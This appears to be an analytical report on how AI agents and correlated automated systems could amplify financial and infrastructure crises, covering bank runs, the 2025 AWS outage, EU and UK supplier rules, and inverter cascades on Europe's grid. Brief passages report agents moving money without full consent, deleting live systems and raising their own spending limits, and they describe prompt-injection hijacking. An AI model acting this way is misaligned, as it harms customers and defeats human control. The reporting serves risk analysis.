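In a bank run, customers who withdraw early get all their money, while those who wait may lose whatever insurance does not cover. Even a depositor who thinks the bank is healthy therefore does best to withdraw if they expect others to, and each withdrawal gives the remaining customers more reason to leave. Economists call this strategic complementarity. Depositors who each act sensibly can cause the failure of a bank that would eventually have repaid them all.

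### A model of running and staying

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada apply this reasoning to AI in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024). They describe a market of human and AI traders who must each choose whether to run or stay after a shock. Running can mean selling assets or withdrawing funds, so a depositor faces much the same choice.

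Let *R* be the system's resilience, meaning the share of players whose exit it can survive, and let *a* be the share who run. A crisis occurs if *a* reaches *R*. A player who runs gets 0 whatever happens. A player who stays always loses *c* but gains *b* if there is no crisis, so the net payoff from staying is *b* − *c* without a crisis and −*c* with one.

Nobody knows *R* exactly. Each player has a private estimate with its own random error, and players may also share a public signal, such as a news report. Suppose at first that there are only private estimates. Players then run if their estimate falls below some cut-off. A player right at the cut-off cannot tell how many others have a gloomier estimate, so every value of *a* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, and the chance that *a* stays below a threshold *T* is simply *T*. That player is indifferent between running and staying when

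*bT* − *c* = 0, or *T* = *c*/*b*.

If staying costs 2 and pays 5, *T* is 0.4. Any system that cannot survive the exit of 40 per cent of its players will then collapse, even if it would have survived had everyone stayed.

Better private information does not change this threshold, because the formula does not include the accuracy of the estimates. When estimates are poor, some players flee a sound system and others stay in one that will fail. As estimates become very accurate, almost everyone stays if the system is above the threshold and runs if it is below. Crises become no more frequent, but more players run in each one, and fewer leave early enough to give warning.

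Shared information is more dangerous. If the public signal is precise enough compared with the private ones, a single threshold no longer determines the outcome. Given the same facts, everyone might stay or everyone might run, depending on what they expect others to do, and a piece of news can trigger the switch. Danielsson and Uthemann take this result from earlier work and argue that it applies to AI systems, which tend to learn from the same data and have similar designs. They do not estimate how strong the effect would be.

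Speed does move the threshold. In this version of the model, AI agents that try to run always succeed, while people succeed only with probability *p*, and a person who fails is no better off than one who stayed. Only successful exits drain the system. If a share *m* of the players are AI agents, then

*T* = (*c*/*b*)[(1 − *m*)*p* + *m*].

If *c*/*b* is again 0.4 and people succeed half the time, the threshold is 0.2 with no AI agents, 0.25 when they are a quarter of the players, and 0.4 when they are all of them. A system with a resilience of 0.22 is therefore safe without AI agents but becomes unsafe when they are a quarter of the players, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

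### The assumptions behind the result

The effect of speed depends on how much more reliably agents can withdraw money than people can. Adding agents raises the threshold at a rate of (*c*/*b*)(1 − *p*), which falls to zero as *p* approaches 1. If customers with a banking app can already withdraw their money as reliably as an agent could, the model predicts that agents will make little difference. Agents would matter most for customers who now react late or not at all.

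The model also doesn't represent time, because all the players choose once. Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises to unfold in minutes or hours rather than days or weeks. This is plausible, but it is their judgement about the technology, not a result of the model. The model has no central bank, deposit insurer or buyer who steps in when prices fall.

In the model, AI agents are rational players who work out what everyone else will do. But the language models in Hansen and Lee's herding experiment often ignored what other traders' decisions implied. Agents like those might miss the start of a run, or they might all withdraw deposits for a bad reason that the model leaves out.

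### A bank with 100 in deposits

A hypothetical bank illustrates the role of timing. It has taken 100 in deposits, kept 20 in cash and lent out the rest. AI agents manage 25 of the 100 in deposits, probably far more than at any real bank today.

Suppose all the agents use the same trigger, such as a news service downgrading the bank. Within minutes they ask to withdraw 25. The bank pays 20 and cannot pay the remaining 5. Once that becomes known, the owners of the other 75 have good reason to withdraw as well.

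Now suppose the agents have different triggers, which go off over five days. The bank pays out 5 a day, so its cash runs out at the end of the fourth day. It still needs another 5, but it has had four days to borrow against its loans or sell some of them.

The bank loses 25 and falls 5 short in both cases, so a forecast of the total outflow would not distinguish between them. Whether the bank survives the first few minutes depends on how much of the money moves together. This bank survives them if no more than 80 per cent of the agent-managed money leaves at once. If agents managed 50 of the deposits, the limit would be 40 per cent.

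### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Customers of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* on the failure, managers expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, the day the state regulator closed the bank. Bloomberg's *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026) puts the first day's loss at a quarter of all deposits. The expected withdrawals would have brought the total to more than four fifths.

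On the first day, people using phones and computers withdrew about the same share of deposits as in the hypothetical bank. Bloomberg attributes the speed partly to social media and digital banking. The customers also resembled one another. American Banker's *Fed's Barr says supervisors need more data on deposit flows* reports that venture capital firms, which invest in start-ups, were a driving force in the run. Customers who belong to one industry and hear the same rumours can therefore behave in correlated ways without sharing software.

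Silicon Valley Bank could not raise the money it needed even in a day. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2023), Barr told bankers later that year that Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, had trouble identifying and moving the assets they could have borrowed against at the Federal Reserve. If a run took minutes, a bank would not have time to start moving those assets.

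The speed of the run did not create Silicon Valley Bank's underlying problems. The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement", citing unmanaged interest-rate risk and heavy reliance on uninsured deposits, and blamed its own supervisors for acting too weakly. In March 2026 it hired an outside party to review the failure again, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted* (2026). If AI agents had noticed the trouble a year earlier and moved deposits out gradually, they might have forced the bank's managers to deal with it sooner.

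### Barr's speech in Milan

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, discussed the subject at a conference on AI in finance in Milan on 16 November 2026. The speech, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), was the fourth he had devoted entirely to AI in a year.

Large banks report that AI agents are already trying to carry out transactions in customers' accounts, and that they cannot verify whether the agents are genuine or whether the customer agreed, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). The reports are hard to weigh because Barr gave no number of incidents and named no banks. His description would fit either a handful of failed logins or a large number of attempts every day.

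CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports Barr's forecast that AI agents could spot a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move money immediately, so that bank runs might develop within minutes. He had both legitimate and rogue agents in mind, and was speaking for himself, not for the Federal Reserve's board. In a survey in the central bank's latest stability report, 87 per cent of contacts named AI as a notable risk. CNA does not list runs by agents among the survey's worries, which it gives as cyberattacks, complicated financing and the chance that slower AI earnings would bring down share prices.

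Barr asked for strict authentication, explicit proof of consent for each action, and technical limits on what an agent can do. He also wants rules that make agents respect norms and values, Infobae reports.

### Proving that the customer agreed

Consent is hard to prove because many agents use the customer's own password. The bank sees an ordinary login, which could come from the customer, an agent following instructions, an agent exceeding them, or a thief. Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, reports two industry leaders' view that banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

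*The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026), by the American law firm Jones Walker, describes a case in which an agent reset a customer's password, changed which accounts could approve transfers and moved $100,000 out, without the customer's full approval. The account is second-hand and does not name the bank. The article also cites 2.5 million American downloads of Meta's Muse agent between 8 and 19 September, which indicates interest in such tools but does not show how many people let them move money.

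A fraudster might also hijack a legitimate agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. For this reason, the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for American banks, argues that agents should not yet have any access to accounts, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. Banks also have a financial interest in that position, because an agent that moves deposits to get better rates would cost them money even if it were secure.

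American law has not settled who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions. FedScoop reports that a nominee for a senior Treasury post would not say who should be liable at a Senate hearing in November, and that some banks want customers to bear the loss. Earlier that month, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for judging AI agents. The framework creates no new requirements, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*.

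Better proof of consent would stop thefts and mistakes, but not necessarily a run, because customers might knowingly tell their agents to move their savings whenever another bank looks safer. A bank could then fail even if every agent was genuine and followed its customer's instructions. Asking customers to confirm each transfer would slow withdrawals by putting a person back into the process, but it would also remove much of the reason for having an agent.

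### Whether existing protections would hold

Deposit insurance is meant to prevent bank runs. Customers whose money is fully insured have little reason to flee a failing bank, and an agent that took this into account would leave their money alone. Agents could even make banks safer by splitting large balances among several banks so that all of the money is insured. But American insurance normally covers only up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and companies often hold far more than that to pay their staff. Insurance also doesn't deter an agent from moving deposits to earn a higher interest rate, and these withdrawals drain just as much cash as those made out of fear.

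A bank can limit how much an agent moves in a day. If the hypothetical bank let agents withdraw each day only a fifth of the money they manage, a shared trigger would again produce five withdrawals of 5. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, a limit that made agents' exits fail as often as people's would return the threshold to its all-human level. The bank has to enforce the limit itself, because agents may not obey one built into their own software. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten* reports tests in which most AI models could raise their own spending limits without human approval. However, a limit also gives customers who fear being locked in a reason to withdraw early, much as traders sell before a trading halt, and it may keep a company from withdrawing enough to pay wages.

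Central-bank lending can cover a shortage of cash at a bank whose assets are worth more than its debts. After Silicon Valley Bank closed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve created an emergency programme that offered banks loans of up to a year, and banks had borrowed about $74 billion from it by 19 April, according to GAO (2023).

Lending in minutes would require most of the work to be done beforehand. American Banker reports that Barr has proposed that large banks pledge assets at the Federal Reserve equal to 40 per cent of their uninsured deposits, and small banks 25 per cent. If half the hypothetical bank's deposits were uninsured, pledging at the 40 per cent rate would let it borrow up to 20, less the lender's safety margin. It would then have nearly 40 available to meet a demand for 25.

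Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, propose loans that start automatically when a market indicator crosses a set level. They argue that agents would be less inclined to run if they expected the central bank to act in time. Automatic loans could encourage banks to take more risk, so the proposal includes collateral requirements. The loans would not save a bank whose assets are worth less than it owes, and lending within seconds leaves little time to check whether a bank is in that position.

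Banks can also hold more cash. Under an international rule called the liquidity coverage ratio, large banks must hold enough easily sold assets to cover the withdrawals the rule assumes over 30 days. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that those assumptions will hold if AI speeds up withdrawals. In a June speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Barr said he expected a push to lower American liquidity requirements and feared that it would make runs more likely or worse.

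The most direct objection is that agents will not move deposits at the same time, or will hardly move them at all. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that agents will empty banks soon. Present evidence supports this view better than a forecast of imminent runs. But inertia is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because customers who sign up for an agent that needs no further instructions no longer have to act for their deposits to move.

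Agents should also react differently to the same news if one owner wants the highest interest rate and another wants to avoid disruption. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that AI can absorb small shocks when agents leave deposits in place. How much agents differ would depend on how many share a model, a news source and a default setting that few customers change. A bank cannot easily find that out, because each agent works for a customer rather than the bank.

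### When the money leaves the country

In 2023, depositors who left smaller American banks often moved to larger ones, which could pass some of the money back. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic when it was under pressure, according to *The Fed's Balance Sheet, Bank Liquidity Requirements, and Lending*, published by the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the largest banks. First Republic still failed in May, but the banks that gained and lost deposits used the same currency and could borrow from the same central bank. Banks in another country may have no reason to help, and their central bank has no duty to lend to a foreign bank that is losing deposits.

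The currency of the deposits matters as much as the border. A central bank can create its own currency without limit, so it can replace lost deposits in that currency. If the hypothetical bank were outside the United States and owed the 25 in dollars, its central bank could lend only the dollars it held or could borrow. The Federal Reserve has standing agreements to supply dollars to a few foreign central banks, but most central banks have no such agreement.

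Savers might instead sell the national currency and buy dollars. The central bank could still lend to the banks that lost deposits, but the sales would push the exchange rate down, and extra lending might push it down further. An agent that watches the exchange rate would then have another reason to sell, creating a feedback loop. This loop could start without trouble at any one bank.

Deposit insurance is also national. The Icelandic bank Landsbanki attracted savers in Britain from 2006, and in the Netherlands from May 2008, with high interest rates on online accounts called Icesave. When the bank failed in October 2008, Iceland's insurance fund could not cover their deposits. The British and Dutch governments compensated the savers, then spent years trying to recover the money. Those savers had to find and open the accounts themselves. AI agents that search across borders for the best rate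 could move many more people's savings into the same foreign bank, and could later withdraw them all at once.

No international body insures depositors worldwide, and the Financial Stability Board can issue guidance but cannot lend. A government whose banks are losing deposits can order them to slow transfers abroad. But if a foreign company made the agent that is withdrawing the money, the government may have no power to make that company change the rule that triggers withdrawals. It also may not learn that savers in neighbouring countries use the same software until banks there start losing deposits too.

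## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Banks and public bodies in many countries run their software on computers owned by foreign companies. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest of these cloud providers, rents out computing power and storage from data centres around the world. On 20 October 2025 a fault in its Virginia operation disrupted services in several countries, and AWS took more than 14 hours to recover fully. The cause was conventional rule-based software, not AI. The outage is relevant to AI agents because it began when two programs interfered with each other, the failure spread from one system to the next, and countries outside the United States had to rely on a foreign company to end it.

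### How a database lost its address

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory. When a program looks up the name of a service, DNS returns the numerical address of a machine that provides it. If the entry is empty, the program cannot connect, even if the machine is working.

The lost address belonged to DynamoDB, a database that AWS's customers and many other AWS services rely on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), two kinds of program keep DynamoDB's DNS entries up to date. A Planner regularly draws up a plan of which machines should receive requests, and an Enactor writes that plan into DNS. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

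Each Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. When it finishes, it deletes plans much older than its own. Both rules are sensible, but on 20 October they combined badly. The plan numbers here are invented:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, confirms that it is newer than the plan in force, and then runs into unusual delays.
2. The Planner keeps working and reaches plan 150.
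3. Enactor B quickly writes plan 150 to every entry and starts to delete old plans.
4. Enactor A finally reaches DynamoDB's main entry and overwrites plan 150 with plan 100, because its check is long out of date.
5. Enactor B deletes plan 100 as too old, which leaves the main entry empty.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could correct, so engineers had to intervene by hand.

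Such a fault can stay hidden for years. For example, if the Planner issues a plan every minute and the clean-up spares the latest 30, the fault occurs only when an Enactor falls more than half an hour behind and then writes at almost exactly the wrong moment. Testing one Enactor by itself would never reveal the problem. AWS had added the extra copies of the Enactor to make the system more reliable, but they also made this conflict possible. AWS owned both programs and could change either one, but if agents from two companies interfered in this way, neither company could see the whole sequence in its own records.

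### Why recovery took all day

AWS restored the missing entries in under three hours, but most of the disruption came afterwards. In London time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:48 | DynamoDB's main address in Virginia disappears |
| 8:38 | Engineers trace the fault to DNS |
| 10:25 | Engineers restore the DNS entries |
| 12:14 | Engineers start to restart the system that manages AWS's servers |
| 13:28 | Customers can start new servers again, though many requests still fail |
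| 17:36 | Engineers turn off an automatic safeguard that is removing healthy machines |
| 21:50 | The server service recovers fully |
| 22:20 | The last of the main services recovers |

Servers that were already running kept working throughout, but customers could not start new ones. The system that manages AWS's physical servers must check in with each one every few minutes, and it stores its records in DynamoDB. These check-ins lapsed while the database was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew them for a huge number of servers at once, and attempts expired before it could complete them.

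A simple queue shows how that can go on indefinitely. Suppose 12,000 servers are waiting, the manager handles 1,000 requests a minute, and each request expires after five minutes. The first 5,000 requests succeed. The other 7,000 expire, and the servers send new requests that queue behind the expired ones. The manager takes seven minutes to clear the expired requests, and by then the new ones have expired too, so it keeps working at full speed without completing any of them. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers eventually ended the loop by limiting new work and restarting machines to empty the queues.

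After the server manager recovered, new servers started before they had a working network connection, so they repeatedly failed and then passed automatic health checks. The extra checks overloaded the checking system, which took whole groups of machines out of service, many of them healthy. This safeguard reduced capacity when customers needed it, and connections improved once engineers turned it off. Some customers' data-analysis systems stayed down until about noon the next day.

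AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also decided to limit how much capacity the health checks can remove at once. A similar limit might be useful for AI agents, since it would cap the damage without anyone having to predict why an agent will go wrong.

### Banks, tax offices and their regulators

The fault began at the start of the European working day. British news organisations reported problems at Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, and on the website of the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS's account of the outage names no customers, so it doesn't show whether these organisations ran their own systems in Virginia or depended on a supplier that did.

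Keeping data in a European data centre gave only partial protection. For about an hour and a half, some users of an AWS data-analysis service could not run queries in any region, because the service relied on systems in Virginia to verify their identities. Some customers outside Virginia also had trouble signing in to manage their systems. Companies that had copied their databases to other regions could still reach the copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged.

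A British regulator could demand information from a British bank that morning, but the bank saw only failed connections. The fault was in AWS's internal records, and AWS's own engineers needed 50 minutes to find it. A regulator also could not have ordered the bank to repair the faulty entry, because only AWS could change it. Britain had a law for overseeing such suppliers, but the Treasury had not yet applied it to any company. The EU published its first list of critical suppliers four weeks after the outage.

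### What AI agents would change

The Enactors could not repair the empty entry. An AI agent in their place might have recognised the problem and restored the last working plan within minutes. It might also have improvised a repair that made things worse, in a system for which even the engineers had no procedure.

There is little evidence from live cloud systems. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, had deleted and rebuilt part of a live system in December 2025, interrupting an AWS cost-tracking service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions, not the AI. On either account, one agent acted alone, so the incident is a warning about permissions but provides little evidence about how agents interact.

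Agents would also make an outage harder to explain afterwards. AWS could reconstruct the faulty sequence because its programs follow fixed rules. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a language model asked to explain its decision will give a plausible answer that may not be true. Microsoft, which sells cloud services and AI, funded their research.

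Agents add another shared supplier, the company that provides the model. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, found third-party AI in 53 per cent of those firms' high-materiality systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). That figure does not show how many suppliers provide the AI or how many of the systems are agents, but the Cambridge survey's figures on model use suggest that there are few important suppliers.

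Firms may not know all their suppliers. Reed and colleagues describe a chain in which one company trains a model, others adapt it, usually on a large provider's cloud, and a bank uses the result. When one company finds a weakness in the model, the others often don't learn of it. An agent can also recruit other agents while it works, so a complete list of suppliers might be out of date within hours.

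If a model provider goes offline, every agent that depends on it may stop at once. These failures are correlated, but the agents haven't caused one another to fail. The agents start to interact when they respond to the outage. Suppose cloud provider A carries 40 per cent of the traffic and providers B and C carry 30 per cent each. If A fails and agents at all its customers independently move their work to B, B's load rises to 70 per cent of the total, more than double its normal level. The extra load alone may then cause B to fail.

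The two problems need different remedies. A second supplier helps a firm whose first supplier has failed, but it also allows everyone to rush to B. Staggering the moves and reserving capacity in advance would reduce the rush. No one has reported an outage in which AI agents caused such a chain between cloud providers.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

Since January 2025, an EU law called the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage their technology risks, report major incidents and keep a register of their technology contracts. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities use those registers to identify critical suppliers. They consider how important a supplier is to the financial system, whether it supports critical functions and how easily firms could replace it, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory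 Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

The law reaches foreign suppliers through their European customers. A financial firm may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if that supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of being designated critical. The authorities can demand information, inspect the supplier and fine it if it refuses to cooperate. Their recommendations on how it should run its systems are not binding, but as a last resort national regulators can make financial firms stop using it.

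The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 providers, including the European subsidiaries of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, along with IBM, SAP and several telecoms and data companies. No company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is on the list. The total was still 19 in summer 2026, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*.

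Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that risk managers doubt how much control this gives the EU over American parent companies. An inspection in Virginia would need Amazon's consent, and the American authorities could object. Another problem, according to A-Team Insight, is that disruptive incidents have come from suppliers not on the list.

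DORA has already improved the evidence. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, about a third of which had effects across borders, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*. PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality* reports that around 8 per cent, or some 270, affected more than ten member states. Almost a third began with third parties, which include other financial firms as well as technology suppliers. However, two thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption to customers and transactions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026).

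The European Supervisory Authorities have begun to include AI in their examinations of critical suppliers and plan to do more in 2027, according to their report *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026). They are mainly concerned about attackers using AI to find weaknesses in shared systems, rather than about firms' agents disrupting one another. In 2027 the European Commission will also ask for advice on the criteria for designating suppliers as critical, which could allow AI developers to be added.

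### The UK regime for critical third parties

Britain's rules for critical third parties took effect in January 2025, but they bind a supplier only after the Treasury designates it (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). The first designations, of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026, almost nine months after the outage. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Again, none is mainly an AI model developer.

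The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can collect information from these suppliers, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. During a major incident, the suppliers must communicate openly with regulators and the firms that depend on them. In an outage like the one in October 2025, regulators could therefore expect AWS to inform them directly, but they couldn't repair its systems themselves.

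Oversight covers only services that matter to the whole financial system. It might cover a model that a bank rents through a designated cloud provider, but it would not cover one that the bank buys directly from an undesignated developer. HM Treasury (2024) expected each designation to take about six months from the regulators' recommendation, while firms can adopt a new model in weeks.

Regulators can also prepare for failures they cannot prevent. British financial firms and authorities rehearsed a global disruption to cloud services in an exercise completed on 8 October 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).

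### What a second supplier costs

Under both regimes, financial firms remain responsible for their dependence on suppliers. The cheapest protection is a copy in another region of the same cloud. This would have helped many customers in October 2025, but not those whose software still sent requests to the Virginia region. A company can also run its service on several providers' clouds. Form3, which processes payments, does this so that payments continue if one provider fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* (2026).

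A firm that weighs only its own losses may reasonably decide against keeping a second copy. Suppose the copy costs £10 million a year and would prevent one serious outage every five years. If that outage would cost the firm £20 million, the copy saves it only £4 million a year. But if the outage would also cost customers and other firms £40 million, the total saving is £12 million a year, which is more than the copy costs. The losses to others are an externality, and they give regulators a reason to require more protection than firms would choose.

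The calculation assumes that the second copy works when needed. The firm needs separate expertise for each cloud and must keep its data consistent between them. The software that coordinates the copies can also fail, as AWS's Enactors did. Regular tests can find some of these problems, but they add to the cost.

A second AI model is cheaper to keep in reserve, because a firm usually pays for a model only when it uses it. Switching an agent to that model in an emergency is riskier, because the replacement may interpret the same instructions differently. The firm therefore has to test every important task on both models and repeat the tests when either changes. The two developers may also rent servers from the same cloud provider, in which case one outage could cut the firm off from both models.

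## Europe's power grid and the solar inverters set to switch off together

A single power grid connects continental Europe from Portugal to Turkey, and it can collapse in seconds. German rules once required hundreds of thousands of solar installations to switch off at the same moment if the grid's frequency rose too high. The case didn't involve AI, but it clearly shows how a rule that is safe for one device becomes dangerous when many devices follow it. AI agents that decide when cars and batteries draw power could create the same problem on the demand side.

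### Why supply must match demand every second

Most power stations generate electricity with heavy rotating machines that turn in step. In continental Europe, they produce a current that alternates 50 times a second, or 50 hertz. The grid's wires store almost no energy, so if customers use more power than the stations supply, the difference comes from the energy of the machines' rotation. The machines slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus of power speeds them up and raises the frequency.

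ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, describes the continental European grid in *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014). Total demand varies between 220 and 440 gigawatts (GW), and the frequency is the same everywhere, apart from effects lasting a few seconds. A power station failure in Spain therefore lowers the frequency in Poland.

Some power stations automatically raise their output when the frequency falls and lower it when the frequency rises. Together they can cover a sudden imbalance of 3 GW, roughly what the grid would lose if two large nuclear units on the same connection failed. They have used all of this reserve once the frequency is 0.2 hertz away from its normal 50 hertz. If the frequency falls to 49 hertz, automatic equipment starts cutting off customers to save the rest of the grid.

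### The 50.2 hertz rule

An inverter converts the current from solar panels into the form the grid uses, and disconnects the panels when it detects a fault. Until April 2011, inverters on Germany's low-voltage networks had to disconnect when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. Such settings were a safety measure. If a neighbourhood is cut off from the main grid, solar panels can keep its wires live and endanger people, and an abnormal frequency is one sign that the neighbourhood has been cut off.

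The rule dated from a time when small generators had little effect on the grid. By 2011 it covered about 315,000 medium-sized and large solar installations with a combined capacity of 9 GW, according to VDE/FNN's *Nachrüstung von Solarstromanlagen zur Lösung der 50,2-Hz-Problematik geplant* (2011), a joint statement by grid operators and the solar industry. The German economics ministry (BMWi) warns in *Grid-related ancillary services* that around 9 GW, three times the reserve, could have shut down abruptly on a sunny day.

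ENTSO-E later counted 14.5 GW of German solar capacity with this setting before any retrofit. It assumed that panels spread across a country produce at most 75 per cent of their combined capacity at any one time, so the possible loss was 10.9 GW. At 50.2 hertz, the reserve stations would already have cut their output by 3 GW. They could reverse that cut and then add another 3 GW, covering 6 GW of the loss and leaving a shortage of 4.9 GW.

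They would also be too slow. If the grid loses *L* gigawatts while demand is *D*, the frequency at first falls each second by

(50/*T*) × (*L*/*D*) hertz,

where *T* is the time the machines would need to reach full speed from standstill at full power. Döring, Beier and colleagues (2018), in *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen*, a study for the German economics ministry, put *T* at 10 seconds. With a typical demand of 360 GW, a loss of 10.9 GW lowers the frequency by about 0.15 hertz a second. It would drop from 50.2 to 49 hertz in eight seconds if nothing pushed back. Inverters disconnect in about a fifth of a second, whereas the reserve takes several seconds to respond.

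### From a surplus to a shortage

The grid had never reached 50.2 hertz in normal operation when VDE/FNN issued its statement, and the experts thought it unlikely to do so. But around midday on 4 May 2012, the frequency stood at about 50.1 hertz without any fault, and two months later a sudden 2 GW loss of demand raised it by 0.08 hertz. Had the two coincided, the frequency would have reached about 50.18 hertz.

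The failure of the cable link that exports power from France to Britain, for example, could remove 2 GW of demand. A fault in the Channel could therefore have switched off solar panels in Bavaria, causing a shortage that would have affected every country on the grid.

ENTSO-E simulated such a fault at a demand of 220 GW and a starting frequency of 50.1 hertz. It assumed that Germany and Italy had finished the retrofits they were then planning. Small generators still disconnected in stages:

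| Frequency reached (hertz) | Generation lost (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| 50.2 | 6,253 |
| 49.8 | 142 |
| 49.7 | 233 |
| 49.6 | 342 |
| 49.5 | 5,288 |

A surplus of 2 GW had become a shortage of about 10 GW, and the grid had to cut off customers. Each device followed its settings, but their correlated behaviour set off a cascade. By disconnecting together, the first group of inverters pushed the frequency down to the level at which the next group disconnects.

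Döring and colleagues object that the simulation combined strong sunshine with very low demand, which normally occurs at night. Instead, they simulated all 8,760 hours of a year, using the small generators that still had risky settings at the end of 2017. The same loss of demand pushed the frequency past 50.2 hertz in almost 400 hours, but always at night, when no more than 0.65 GW of generation switched off. A serious midday failure would have needed a larger disturbance or a weakened reserve.

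The researchers were more worried about a fall in frequency than a rise. If a 3 GW power station failed when the frequency was already at 49.9 hertz, the frequency would drop below 49 hertz in 341 hours of the year, mainly during the day at weekends and on holidays. A major cause was that small generators outside Germany disconnected between 49.5 and 49.8 hertz.

### The German retrofit and the common rules

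Germany ordered a retrofit in July 2012 through the *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2012). Where possible, installers had to set inverters to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. Older inverters that could only switch off were assigned one of sixteen cut-off frequencies from 50.25 to 51 hertz, with the affected capacity spread evenly among them. If 9 GW were divided this way, each step would remove less than 0.6 GW, well within the reserve, and the first few steps might correct the surplus before the rest took effect.

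The change was technically small, often a software update or a new setting. VDE/FNN estimated that it would cost €65 million to €175 million, or about €200 to €560 per installation. But an installer had to visit most sites. Remote maintenance often worked only for installations far larger than 100 kilowatts, according to FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011). The last deadline was the end of 2014. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reports that the programme had reached 200,000 installations by August of that year, and that the number of network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers involved had caused delays.

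ENTSO-E also set a limit for the whole continental grid. No more than 4.5 GW of actual output should disconnect at 50.2 hertz. Countries would share this limit in proportion to the output each had at risk before any retrofit. Germany's share was 3.16 GW, France's 0.48 GW and Belgium's 0.27 GW. By the end of 2018 Germany had finished this part of its programme, which covered about 500,000 installations. Döring and colleagues estimated that between 2.65 and 3.35 GW of German output could still disconnect, so Germany was close to its limit but may have exceeded it.

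France, Belgium and the Czech Republic preferred to wait for their old inverters to wear out, which manufacturers expected to take 10 to 20 years. A country that retrofits its inverters pays the full cost, but every country on the grid gets some of the protection, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.

In 2016 the EU adopted a common connection code for new equipment. It requires generating units of 800 watts or more to stay connected when the grid frequency is between 47.5 and 51.5 hertz, though only for a limited time near either end of that range. The code stops countries from adding to the problem but does not by itself change the inverters already on people's roofs.

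AI agents would be easier to correct than inverters, because their developers can usually update them remotely. But a remote update could also give all of a developer's agents a bad setting overnight.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Automatic disconnections helped cause the blackout in continental Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. In the official investigation, 49 experts from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators attributed the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations, poor voltage control and a cascade of disconnecting generators (ENTSO-E, 2026). None of the causes in their final report involves AI.

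This failure began with voltage, which is like electrical pressure and, unlike frequency, differs from place to place. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power. In Spain, many renewable generators did not adjust how much they absorbed when the voltage changed, and some conventional generators absorbed less than the rules required.

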